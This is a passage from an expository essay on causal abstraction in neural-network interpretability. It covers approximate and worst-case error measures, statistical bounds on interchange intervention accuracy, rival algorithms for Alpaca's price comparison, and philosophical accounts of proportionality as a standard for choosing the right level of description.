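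The score also depends on how similarity is measured. In a further test by Asiaee, counting matching predictions gave a score of 0.674 at a swap chance of 0.5, while comparing the full output probabilities gave 0.578. At swap chances of 0.2 or less, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

### Average and worst-case error

An average can hide a rare failure that matters a great deal. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore start from the worst case. Their running example is a climate model that reduces winds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific to two variables, one of which has El Niño among its values. For every allowed intervention and background condition, they compare the high-level states that the two routes produce. With d for the distance between two such states, and i covering both the intervention and the background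 condition, the error is

the maximum over i of d( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(M, ω(i)) ).

If this maximum is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction. An α of 0 gives exact abstraction again.

The paper also defines less strict measures. One averages the error over background conditions but still uses the worst-case intervention. Another gives the probability that the error reaches some threshold, for users who can tolerate small errors but not large ones. A third averages over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring it to an average of 70°F, but nobody who sets a thermostat intends this. Beckers and colleagues argue that excluding such rare cases is often the point of an abstraction, as when we apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium.

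When outputs are simply right or wrong, the strictest measure is of little use because a single failed swap puts the error at its maximum. A model with an IIA of 0.999 does no better than one with 0.50. Averaging the error within each high-level intervention and taking the worst average is more informative. The misplaced B1 is wrong on 31% of all swaps, but on 25% of those that set B1 to 1 and 37.5% of those that set it to 0. This breakdown would show when a variable always fails on a value it rarely takes, even if the overall IIA stayed high.

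Beckers and colleagues leave the distance function open because the right choice depends on what the user cares about. One researcher may need correct predictions of a person's height and not mind errors about gender, while another may need the reverse. Each of two approximate models can then be better for a different researcher, which could not happen if one of them fitted exactly.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested circuits that researchers had proposed for three language-model tasks, looking for the inputs on which each circuit did worst. It ran each circuit on a million pairs of a clean and a corrupted input and measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's. For two tasks, choosing the right name and completing a docstring (a description of a piece of code), the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations from the mean. The circuit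 for the third task, which involves choosing a larger number, had a much smaller worst error. The largest of a million independent draws from a bell curve would be almost five standard deviations from the mean, so a distance of five is not very surprising by itself. The worst pairs are still worth inspecting because they may have something in common that the average doesn't show.

### Guarantees for a sampled score

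Researchers usually test only a sample of the possible swaps, so the reported IIA is an estimate, and Asiaee supplies error margins for it. If a researcher decides in advance to run 1,000 swaps, a standard bound puts the true IIA within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence. That bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. A margin that allows for stopping at any time is about 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps.

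A more elaborate method gives a smaller margin when the results vary little. For one compressed digit network, it needed 342 tests to certify an IIA of at least 0.95, compared with 9,849 for the simpler method. It can also show whether a difference between rivals is real. Asiaee ran two compressed networks on the same swaps, and their scores differed by 3.3 points. The simpler method gave a margin of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been chance, but it exceeded the more elaborate method's margin of 1.6 points.

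Researchers may also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to recover the average over the original distribution. They need a further correction when they choose the best of many candidates. If they try 100 locations for a variable and report the highest score, an ordinary 95% interval for that location is too optimistic. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error probability by 100. Many DAS results need such a correction because they are the best over several layers, positions and training runs.

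*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) aims to certify that a model's predictions hold for every intervention up to a stated cost, which is a stronger guarantee. It audited 50 networks that read images of digits. In one example, two networks that looked the same in the recorded data gave opposite answers to each of the first four interventions. In one group of networks, whose internal readings of some digits varied with the handwriting, 1% of certificates were void, but a validation step caught all of these. For high-level models that an algorithm learns from data, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions, a bound on the approximation error shrinks in proportion to the training loss.

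None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing. Asiaee says that a certificate covers only a stated metric and distribution, and does not show that the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. A parasite feature that passes nearly every swap would qualify for a certificate as easily as a variable the network uses.

### Four models of price comparison

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to rank rival algorithms in a large language model, and it shows how researchers interpret imperfect scores. The researchers asked Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions, to say yes if a price lay between two limits and no otherwise. Prices ran from $0.00 to $9.99, and the limits were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Even with this restriction,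 it was right only 85% of the time.

The researchers proposed four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The first has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, and the second adds a variable for whether it is below the upper limit. The third computes the midpoint of the two limits, then checks whether the price is within half the bracket's width of that midpoint. The fourth stores both limits as a single value and compares the price with them in one step. The researchers looked for each algorithm's variables with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. They searched seven layers and a range of positions in the prompt, with three training runs for each. The table gives the highest score at any layer and position, and the approximate score of a random rotation.

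| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Above the lower limit; below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both limits as one value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The raw scores understate the gap because swapping the last two algorithms' variables changes the correct answer less often, which gives them a higher baseline. On a scale where the random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's task accuracy is 1, the midpoint algorithm scores about 0.4, the single-value algorithm about 0.5, and both algorithms with separate comparisons at least 1. Scores can exceed 1 because a swap can correct an answer that the network would otherwise get wrong. These results are good evidence that Alpaca compared the price with the limits separately.

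The one-variable algorithm's higher score (0.90 against 0.86) is not a reason to prefer it. That algorithm is the two-variable one with a step left out, so the two are compatible descriptions of the network. Their scores also come from different tests, since only the two-variable algorithm is tested with swaps of the second comparison. Wu and colleagues note that finding places for two variables at once is harder and slightly lowers the scores.

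They also tried a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. The best alignment in its first layer reached 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. So scores of around 0.70, including those of the two losing algorithms, are unimpressive. The random model's alignments fell to 0% when the researchers changed the prompts. Alpaca's alignments still reached 0.83 when unrelated text came before the instruction, and also when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

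Alpaca's errors are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues tested the two-variable algorithm on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, and IIA was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on inputs it got right. Scores across layers and positions followed much the same pattern as before, so the researchers suggest that Alpaca used the same mechanism and narrowly missed the correct output. But they also point out that a high-level model could reach an IIA of 100% on an imperfect network if it predicted the network's errors. None of their four algorithms can predict errors, because they always give the correct answer.

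### Different models for different inputs

Letting the algorithm depend on the input can improve the fit. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then examined what each layer held. Each candidate model had one inner variable, which was a single number, the sum of two of the numbers, or the total. DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every candidate except the total fitted only partly, and the sum of the first two numbers fitted best among the partial sums.

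The researchers suspected that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs, so a combined model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a candidate to each. To find the groups, they recorded how well each candidate did on swaps between every pair of inputs. For each candidate, they then collected inputs, starting with those on which it did best overall, until adding more would have brought the group's average IIA below a chosen level. They kept the largest group, removed its inputs and repeated the process with the rest.

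Any input left over goes to the trivial model, which here contains only the total. That model fits perfectly, but only because it leaves out how the network reaches the total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both IIA and coverage, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. Requiring a higher IIA generally lowers coverage.

Their second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". This can be done by evaluating the bracket first and then applying the outer "not", or by moving the "not" inside and evaluating "X or not Y". The task has 64 possible inputs, and the researchers examined layer 10. At an IIA of 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs in the comparisons they describe, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At an IIA of 80%, all the models, single and combined, covered every input. Results for the addition task at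 layer 7 were similar, with combinations covering more inputs than single models only at the stricter IIA levels.

These gains are smaller than they look because the score counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. Suppose one model fits 32 of the 64 inputs perfectly, and a second model fits another 16. Coverage rises from 50% to 75%, but the combined model has to get right only 31% of the 4,032 ordered pairs of different inputs, up from 25% for the first model alone. Each model is also scored only on inputs selected because it does well on them, so a perfect IIA is partly a result of the selection. Running the same selection on random alignments would show how much coverage it can produce without any real structure.

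Grouping inputs by model also lengthens the description. If no simple rule determines which of three models applies, listing the model for each of 64 inputs takes about 101 bits. A rule such as "the network adds the first two numbers when they are small" would be a discovery about the network, whereas an arbitrary list might only record where each model happened to fit.

### An error or part of the computation?

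Geiger and colleagues raise the same difficulty in their 2026 paper on computational explanation, using an example with a single exception. They imagine a network that nearly implements the algorithm for hierarchical equality. For one pair of unequal objects, the part that corresponds to B2 goes into the state it normally has for equal ones, and the network gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network mistook the two objects for equal ones. But if we replace B2 with B2\*, which follows the same rule except that it returns 1 for this pair, the new model fits the network exactly. By their definition, the network then implements the model with B2\*, and the original algorithm is only an approximation.

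An exact repair of this kind isn't always available. Beckers and colleagues describe a chain in which X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3. If we group X1 with X3 as one high-level variable and keep X2 as the other, each high-level variable affects the other, so no model without a loop can fit exactly with this grouping. When an exact repair does exist, we need a reason to prefer the model that fits less well.

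Geiger and colleagues suggest that correction might explain why an algorithm that fits a network only approximately can still be the right description. If the larger system treats wrong answers as errors and tends to adjust afterwards, the algorithm describes an ideal towards which the network moves. This makes sense for a child who is still learning or a network in training, but is less helpful for a network whose weights no longer change. Correction also usually acts on answers, and several algorithms can give the same correct answers, so correction alone cannot identify the inner variables. A description of where a system is heading may also be a poor description of what it does now.

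They also suggest that the original algorithm is simpler, and that generally ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. But the two models differ on only one pair of objects, and the model with the exception is right about that pair. Simplicity is a good reason not to add unobserved exceptions, but a weaker reason to leave out an observed one. The simple model is still easier to remember and use, which may be enough for many purposes.

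Harding and others also require that a state be able to misrepresent what it represents. If we rewrite the rule for B2 whenever the network goes wrong, the variable never misrepresents anything in an ordinary run. It comes to mean "the objects are equal, or they are this particular unequal pair". To say that the network represents equality and sometimes gets it wrong, we have to prefer a less accurate model.

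This shows what follows if the network represents equality, but not that the network does represent it. Someone who doubts that it does can accept B2\* and its odd content. The requirement may also be easier to meet than the argument assumes. To explain how B2 could misrepresent, Geiger and colleagues give the example of an intervention that sets it to "different" when the two faces are the same. The same intervention makes B2\* misrepresent, so the model with the exception also allows for error.

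The hand-built network suggests that a wrong answer can be both an error and part of the computation. The network gives wrong answers on real-valued inputs where one difference is more than 199 times the other. These answers follow from the weight of 0.99, which is as much a part of the network as any other weight, so a complete causal description has to include them. They are also errors, because someone built the network to judge equality. Whether something is an error depends on a purpose or standard, and interventions on the network do not supply one.

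### What an exception is worth

Counting bits makes the appeal to simplicity more precise. The principle of minimum description length favours the model with the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and the corrections needed to recover the data. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that both people and neural networks learn and generalise in ways consistent with such principles.

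Suppose we run 1,000 tests with a yes-or-no output. A simple model predicts 96% of the results correctly, and the same model with an exception added predicts 99%. To recover all the results from either model's predictions, we only need to know which predictions were wrong, because the output has only two possible values. With an error rate of e, an efficient code uses −log₂(e) bits for each error and −log₂(1 − e) bits for each success. The simple model therefore needs 40 × 4.64 + 960 × 0.059, or about 242 bits, and the model with the exception needs 10 × 6.64 + 990 × 0.0145, or about 81 bits.

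| Number of tests | Corrections to the 96% model | Corrections to the 99% model | Most the exception may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 bits | 81 bits | 161 bits |
| 100 | 24 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |

So the exception is worth adding after 1,000 tests if we can state it in fewer than about 161 bits. A bare list of the 30 tests it repairs would take about 190 bits, so we wouldn't add it under this rule. This is reasonable, since a list only moves the corrections into the model. An exception for one misread pair of objects could take far fewer bits. If there are 64 possible pairs, six bits are enough to identify one, and that entry might explain every failed swap in which the pair appears.

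The calculation assumes that we already know which inputs and interventions were tested and need to encode only the results. It treats the errors as having no pattern beyond their frequency, although swaps that share an input will often fail together. Each test must also be new, because repeating a swap on a network with fixed weights gives no new information. The length of the exception depends on the language we write it in. For example, "more than 199 times" is short in a language with numbers and multiplication but long in one with only a list of objects. The total also leaves out the alignment map, whose complexity raises separate problems.

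Even if we accept all these assumptions, the rule cannot establish which description is true. An exception that takes 50 bits to state becomes worth adding only after about 310 tests, although the network computes the same thing before and after that point. More evidence just justifies including more detail. The rule may also give a tie. Two algorithms with different inner variables could each predict 99% of the test results and take the same number of bits to state. If they predict different results for some further swap, at least one of them is wrong there.

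## Proportionality as a standard for choosing causes

If we choose between models by description length, the right amount of detail depends on how many tests we run. Many philosophers of causation hold that it depends instead on the effect, and that a cause should include whatever made a difference to the effect and nothing else. This requirement, called proportionality, seems to suit high-level models, which merge states of a network because the differences between them don't matter later in the computation.

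### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Stephen Yablo introduced the proportionality requirement in "Mental Causation" (1992). In one of his examples, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Because she would have pecked at any other shade of red, citing the target's being scarlet as the cause, rather than its being red, seems too specific. James Woodward's essay *Proportionality* (2021) faults the scarlet answer for omitting that other shades of red would also have made her peck.

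Yablo's main concern was whether the mind can cause anything. When someone in pain winces, the underlying brain state may seem to be the whole cause, leaving no causal role for the pain. Yet the person would probably have winced even if the pain had had a slightly different basis in the brain, so the pain is related to the exact brain state as red is to scarlet.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, gives precise conditions. One event x screens off another event y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A less specific event counts as part of a more specific one, so the target's being red is part of its being scarlet. An event c causes an effect e only if

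1. no part of c screens c off from e, and
2. c screens off from e everything that c is part of.

The first condition excludes causes that are too specific. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so being red screens off being scarlet. The second condition excludes causes that are not specific enough. Being coloured is part of being red, but Sophie would not have pecked if the target had been some other colour. Being red meets both conditions.

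### When a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one

Yablo was replying to an argument that Jaegwon Kim had developed. According to Kim's exclusion principle, if one property is enough to cause an effect, no distinct property that depends on it can also cause that effect. Since mental properties depend on neural ones, the principle seems to imply that mental properties cause nothing.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, test Kim's exclusion principle on an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. Their program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so the same intention could have had a different neural basis.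 Kim's principle implies that the exact firing pattern, not the intention, caused the reach.

List and Menzies think that this gets the case the wrong way round. They say that F makes a difference to G if two things hold:

- in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present
- in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent

Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. The proportional cause of the recovery is a dose of at least 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" is too broad, because 100 mg would not have worked, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because 200 mg would have worked too.

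On this account, whether one level excludes the other depends on the facts of the case. If the effect would also have followed from other realisations of the higher-level property, that property is the cause and the particular realisation is not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. If the effect depended on the actual realisation, there can be causes at both levels.

### The first pair in the hand-built network

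The hand-built network for hierarchical equality has the same structure as these examples. When the first pair is unequal, the hidden units h1 and h2 are (1,0) or (0,1), depending on which object is larger. If the second pair is also unequal, the network answers yes in either state. If the second pair is unequal but the first is equal, it answers no.

Suppose the hidden state in one run is (1,0) and the answer is yes. If the first pair had differed without producing (1,0), it would have produced (0,1), and the answer would still have been yes. So "the first pair differs" screens off "(1,0)", which is too specific by Yablo's first condition. If we hold the second pair fixed, "the first pair differs" meets both conditions. The algorithm's variable B1 merges exactly (1,0) and (0,1), so proportionality and constructive abstraction give the same grouping here.

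List and Menzies' account gives a less definite result. Their second condition requires the answer to be no in all relevantly similar situations where the state is not (1,0). If these include (0,1), the answer is still yes in some of them, so (1,0) is not a cause. But changing just one object in a (1,0) input pair always makes the pair match. If only such small changes count as relevantly similar, the answer is no in all of them, and (1,0) makes a difference. List and Menzies allow similarity to vary with context. In an interpretability experiment, researchers decide which situations count as similar, perhaps without noticing, when they choose base and source inputs.

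### Woodward's version

Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) starts from a much weaker condition on causation. X causes Y, in given background conditions, if some intervention that changes the value of X would change Y. Both claims about the pigeon meet this condition, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking. Woodward objects to the scarlet claim because it leaves out some of what pecking depends on. Reporting a dependence that does not exist is a worse fault, because it makes the claim false.

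In 2010 Woodward proposed that a proportional cause should convey when each alternative state of the effect would occur, and that every alternative state of the cause should make a difference to the effect. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to a similar principle in 2012. Suppose Y is a function of X that gives 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. The cause "X = 3" is then more specific than necessary, but it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6. Woodward accepts this and concedes that the example also counts against his second requirement.

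In the current version, extra detail is no longer a fault. Among causal claims that meet the minimal condition and concern the same effect, we should prefer, other things being equal, those that more fully represent what the effect depends on. A variable with a value for every shade, together with a list of the shades that make Sophie peck, does as well as a variable for red or not red, so proportionality permits the coarser variable but does not require it.

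A fact that Woodward calls conditional irrelevance justifies the permission. Given that the target is red, its exact shade makes no difference to pecking. Given a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, almost all differences between its molecular states have no effect on its large-scale behaviour. In the network, given whether the first pair differs, which of h1 and h2 is on makes no difference to any later unit. A model with B1 therefore loses nothing that the answer depends on. But a model with a three-valued variable in place of B1 is no worse by this standard, so choosing between them requires some other standard of detail.

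Woodward also requires an explanation to show what the outcome depends on. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, but said in the 1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. The answer may have followed from the theory, but nobody had derived it. Similarly, a neural network's weights determine every answer it would give, but a printout of them does not show what those answers depend on.

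### Which variables can compete

All these versions compare variables that someone has already proposed. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this is the problem, because interventionists such as Woodward allow anything with at least two values to be a variable.

A variable could have only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values of cause and effect match one to one. By the 2010 version, this variable is as proportional as one with the values red and not red. The same thing could happen by accident in an interpretability experiment. If the first object in a pair is never smaller than the second in the test data, (h1, h2) is always (0,0) or (1,0). When the second pair is unequal, these two values match the two answers one to one, and the data don't show that (1,0) is too specific.

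One obvious repair is to require that the variable cover every way the effect could occur or fail to occur, but Franklin-Hall replies that this goes too far in the other direction. A pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain, so the most proportional cause would be "a red target or food or tickling or stimulation". Similarly, the best explanation of a fall in the number of rabbits would cite a rise in foxes or a flood or hunters or influenza. Franklin-Hall says such explanations suffer from "explanatory hypoxia" because they reveal so little about what happened.

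The range also matters in the network. If the range includes the state (1,1), which only an intervention can produce, the proportional cause is "at least one of the two units is on". If it does not, "the two units have different values" is just as good.

Woodward's current version deals with the scarlet–cyan variable, which omits all the other colours. Woodward's reply to the long disjunction is that it treats several variables as values of one. An experimenter can change the target's colour without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold would block the effect of the target but not that of the tickling. A model with separate variables is better by Woodward's standard because it represents these facts and the lumped variable does not.

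This reply is good as long as we can tell which variables are separate. Woodward gives no general account of when to combine variables, but suggests that if two variables are fully distinct, every combination of their values should be possible. B1 and B2 pass this test, but so do the two variables of the re-carved model with the same states.

Thomas Blanchard defended interventionism in another way in 2020. Interventionists think explanations should identify changes that would have altered the outcome, and Blanchard argues that moderately abstract explanations do this best. This seems right for a person deciding what to do. Someone who wants the pigeon to stop pecking can act on "the target was red", but learns little from "something that makes it peck was present".

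Franklin-Hall considers two other ways to limit the variables. One is to admit only natural properties, but if we identify these by looking at what scientists already use, we haven't explained why those are the right ones. The other, suggested by John Campbell, is to prefer variables that we can currently manipulate. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then change with our tools. For neural networks, this limit would exclude almost nothing, because a researcher can set any activation, or any combination of them, to any value.

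Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. A modeller should be able to defend the choice, but there need not be one objectively right set. Once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions on them. If Halpern and Hitchcock are right, proportionality can help us choose among candidate causes but can't supply an objective list of candidates.

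### A variable that repeats the answer

The network also has a variable that fits the answer better than B1 and B2 do. Let Z be 1 if h1 + h2 equals h3 + h4, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary runs, Z is 1 exactly when the answer is yes. The following argument makes trouble for proportionality:

1. The only thing to be explained is the network's answer.
2. A cause is most proportional to an effect when each of its values brings about a different state of the effect.
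3. Z has one value for yes and one for no. B1 and B2 together have two combinations for each, since the answer is yes both when the two pairs match and when they both differ.
4. So Z is more proportional to the answer than B1 and B2 are.
5. A model in which the inputs fix Z and Z fixes the answer only restates the task.

Proportionality therefore favours an empty description. The same problem arises at any layer that all the information passes through. We can group the layer's states by the answer they lead to, and the resulting variable is perfectly proportional to the answer, whatever algorithm the network uses.

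Yablo's conditions give the same result if we stop holding the second pair fixed. Suppose both pairs differ and the answer is yes. "The first pair differs" fails the second condition. It is part of "both pairs differ" but does not screen it off, because the answer would have been no if the second pair had matched. "Both pairs differ" fails the first condition, because "the pairs are alike in whether they match" screens it off. This last description, which Z records, passes both conditions.

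Franklin-Hall comes close to this argument in the last step of the case against interventionism. Also preferring stable causes, meaning those whose effects depend on fewer background conditions, would count against the long disjunction. Red targets cause pecking only in the light, and other causes of pecking need other conditions, so the disjunction needs more of them than any single cause does. But this preference would not count against a variable with those conditions built in. Such a variable has one value in every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck and another value in all the rest, so it is proportional, covers every possibility and depends on no background conditions. Franklin-Hall compares the resulting explanation to Molière's joke about the doctor who says that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to induce sleep.

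Woodward can reject the second premise, because the current version does not penalise extra distinctions. B1 and B2, together with the rule that compares them, convey everything that Z does about the answer. They also convey more, because if we change h1 and h2 but leave h3 and h4 alone, we can work out the new answer from B1 and B2 but not from the old value of Z. For the hand-built network, where separate units hold the two comparisons, this is a good reason to prefer the algorithm. For a trained network, we would first have to show that it makes two separate comparisons, which is often the point in dispute.

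Denying the first premise helps more. People who ask which algorithm a network uses want to know how it reaches its answers, so they also want an explanation of what happens inside it. In the second hidden layer of the hand-built network, g3 and g4 record whether each pair differs. Z does not determine their values, since it is the same when both pairs match and both units are 0 as when both pairs differ and both units are 1. B1 is perfectly proportional to g3, and B2 to g4. Together, B1 and B2 have one combination of values for each state the second layer reaches. The state (1,0) is still too specific, because (0,1) has the same effect on every unit in that layer.

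Proportionality therefore selects the standard algorithm when the effect is the second layer, but this result depends on the choice of layer. If we want to explain the first hidden layer, (1,0) and (0,1) are different effects, and a proportional cause must specify which object was larger. If we want to explain every unit, we need nearly all the detail of the network. Proportionality determines the right amount of detail for a given effect, but a researcher must give independent reasons for wanting to explain that effect.

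### Models that divide the same states differently

Adding effects does not always help, because proportionality has little to say about some pairs of models in the first place. Franklin-Hall distinguishes two ways in which explanations of a car crash can differ. One may cite the wet road and another the driver's anger, and these are separate factors. Or one may cite a speed of 50 mph and another a speed above 30 mph, which are descriptions of the same factor in more or less detail. Proportionality applies straightforwardly only to pairs like the two speeds. This suggests a second argument:

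1. Proportionality ranks two candidates only if one of them adds detail to the other.
2. Two models can be equally detailed and merge different states, so that neither adds detail to the other.
3. So proportionality does not rank such models.

The two algorithms for exclusive or (XOR) are an example. The table gives the values of their inner variables.

| Input | OR, AND | Only first is 1, only second is 1 | Answer |
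|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each algorithm has three inner states for two answers, so each makes one distinction that does not affect the answer. The first separates (0,0) from (1,1), and the second separates (0,1) from (1,0). Neither algorithm is a coarser version of the other, and both are equally far from perfect proportionality to the answer, yet a network could use only one of them.

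One could deny the first premise and let every candidate cause compete with every other. Yablo calls this stronger requirement "superproportionality" and rejects it. A cause would have to screen off every other candidate and be screened off by none. Yablo estimates how often a cause would meet this requirement by supposing that any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other. The chance that no candidate qualifies is 56% with two candidates and 98% with five. The independence assumptions are rough, but the requirement is plainly hard to meet.

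Proportionality also favours late causes. Once a later event in a causal chain has occurred, whether the earlier ones occurred usually makes no difference to the effect. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) makes this point against a similar criterion of Bas van Fraassen's, under which we would always cite the later cause. Applied to a neural network, it would have us explain every answer by the last layer.

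Intermediate effects can sometimes decide between the two models. If some later unit responds differently to the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), a model with only OR and AND leaves out something that this unit depends on, while the other model includes it. But to use this test, we need to know which later responses are part of the computation and which the network ignores. If we compare only complete states, the test also can't separate models whose variables are invertible re-descriptions of each other, such as the original and re-carved models of hierarchical equality, because they draw the same distinctions.

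### What a listener needs to know

Harding and colleagues derive proportionality from the purpose of explanation. In their account, a speaker answers a "why" question for a listener who has a decision to make, and the explanation is good to the extent that it improves that decision.

In their version of the pigeon case, the listener knows that the pigeon pecked at a scarlet target and would not peck at an empty one. The listener does not know whether it would also peck at crimson or blue, which leaves four possibilities. The listener must decide which colours of target to buy for a demonstration, and earns a reward only for buying exactly the colours the pigeon pecks at. In fact, the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson but not blue.

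The speaker can say that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, because it was red, because it was scarlet or blue, or because it was coloured. If the speaker says "red", the listener concludes that crimson works too and blue does not, since the speaker would have said "coloured" if every colour worked. If the speaker says "scarlet", the listener concludes that only scarlet works, since otherwise a broader word would have been more useful. That conclusion is wrong, even though the target's being scarlet was a cause of the pecking.

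Suppose the listener starts out thinking the four possibilities equally likely, and both people reason perfectly. Without an explanation, the listener has a one in four chance of buying the right targets. The explanation "red" raises that chance to one, but the over-specific "scarlet" lowers it to zero, which makes it worse than no explanation.

The effect depends on what is easy to say. English has no single word for "scarlet or blue", so a speaker might avoid that phrase even if it were correct. A listener who hears "scarlet" can no longer rule out that blue also works. Harding and colleagues think people would interpret the answer this way.

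When we apply this account to the network, the better explanation depends on what the person asking needs to know, even though the network and its causal relations stay the same. Someone who wants to know which inputs would have led to a yes should be told that the first pair differed, because if told that the hidden state was (1,0), they may wrongly infer that it matters which object is larger. Someone who is about to set the hidden units by hand should be told the hidden state, because they need the specific values.

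The account explains why proportionality is usually but not always a virtue. It does not solve the problem of choosing variables, because Harding and colleagues assume that all the possibilities the listener considers have the same variables. They note that explanations are often most useful when they introduce new variables. High-level models of neural networks usually do this, since someone who looks only at the activations has no variable for whether the first pair matches.

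### A condition on causation or on explanation?

Proportionality could give us grounds to call a rival model false only if it is a condition on causation, because then violating it can make a causal claim false. If it is instead a condition on good explanation, a claim that violates it may be true but less helpful.

List and Menzies adopt the first reading, since they present their conditions as truth conditions for making a difference. Yablo's later conditions also state when one event causes another, but his 1992 position is less clear. Woodward's 2018 paper denies that Yablo made proportionality necessary for a causal claim to be true, while the 2021 essay attributes to Yablo the view that the scarlet claim is false in this case. Woodward and Harding and colleagues adopt the second reading. Harbecke (2021), in *Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept*, examines both readings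 across the main theories of causation. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, regards the concept as neutral between them.

The second reading seems better. Woodward points out that the proportionality of a causal claim, unlike its truth, comes in degrees. Shapiro and Sober's function is a clear case of a cause that is more specific than necessary, and the network is another. Every later unit depends only on the sum of h1 and h2, so on the first reading the state (1,0) would not be a cause of anything in the later layers, although changing it to (0,0) can reverse the answer. A defender of the first reading could say this only means that it made no difference whether the state was (1,0) or (0,1), which is true but equally compatible with the second reading.

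Even if proportionality is a condition on causation, as on the first reading, that does not make a more detailed causal model false. Halpern and Hitchcock separate a model's equations, which describe what would happen under interventions, from claims about what actually caused what in a particular case. Suppose we replace B1 with a variable that has different values for (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and adjust the rule for the answer. The new model correctly predicts the result of every swap. On the first reading we can't say that the value (1,0) caused a particular answer, but the model's equations don't imply that it did. This reading also doesn't help us choose between two models that divide the same states differently, such as the two algorithms for XOR, because proportionality to the answer does not rank them.

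## How fine or coarse the description should be

Replacing B1 with a three-valued variable makes the algorithm for hierarchical equality more detailed and no less accurate. We could keep adding detail until the model has a variable for every unit, or remove detail until only the inputs and the answer are left. Both extremes fit the network perfectly. The most detailed model is the network itself, with τ and ω leaving everything unchanged, so the two routes are identical and must agree. The least detailed model uses a single rule to get the answer directly from the inputs. It has no inner variables, so it covers only interventions on the inputs and the answer, and it agrees with the network on all of them.

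Many other models lie between these extremes. For the hand-built network with inputs of 0 and 1, they include the following:

| Inner variables | Inner states that ordinary runs produce |
|---|---|
| All eight hidden units | 9 |
| The state of (h1, h2) and the state of (h3, h4) | 9 |
| B1 and B2 | 4 |
| B1 only | 2 |
| None | 1 |

Suppose models of a network are ordered from fine to coarse, each a constructive abstraction of the one before it. If one of them fits the network exactly, so do all the coarser ones, because an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction. Intervention tests can rule out a coarse model that discards something the effect depends on, as total cholesterol discards the difference between LDL and HDL when the effect is heart disease. They can't rule out a model for being too detailed or for leaving out steps.

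*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a food scientist who replaces the grams of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) in a dish with its calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat then have the same value, 36. If body mass depends on the three nutrients only through this sum, the calorie model and the nutrient model both fit, and the scientist needs another reason to choose between them.

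### Four philosophical standards

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns its procedure and representations, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out the procedure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. Interpretability researchers are looking for the first two, since we already know the implementation level, which consists of multiplications by known weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place faithfulness at the algorithmic level, meaning that a faithful explanation has to go through the same stages as the network as well as produce the same outputs.

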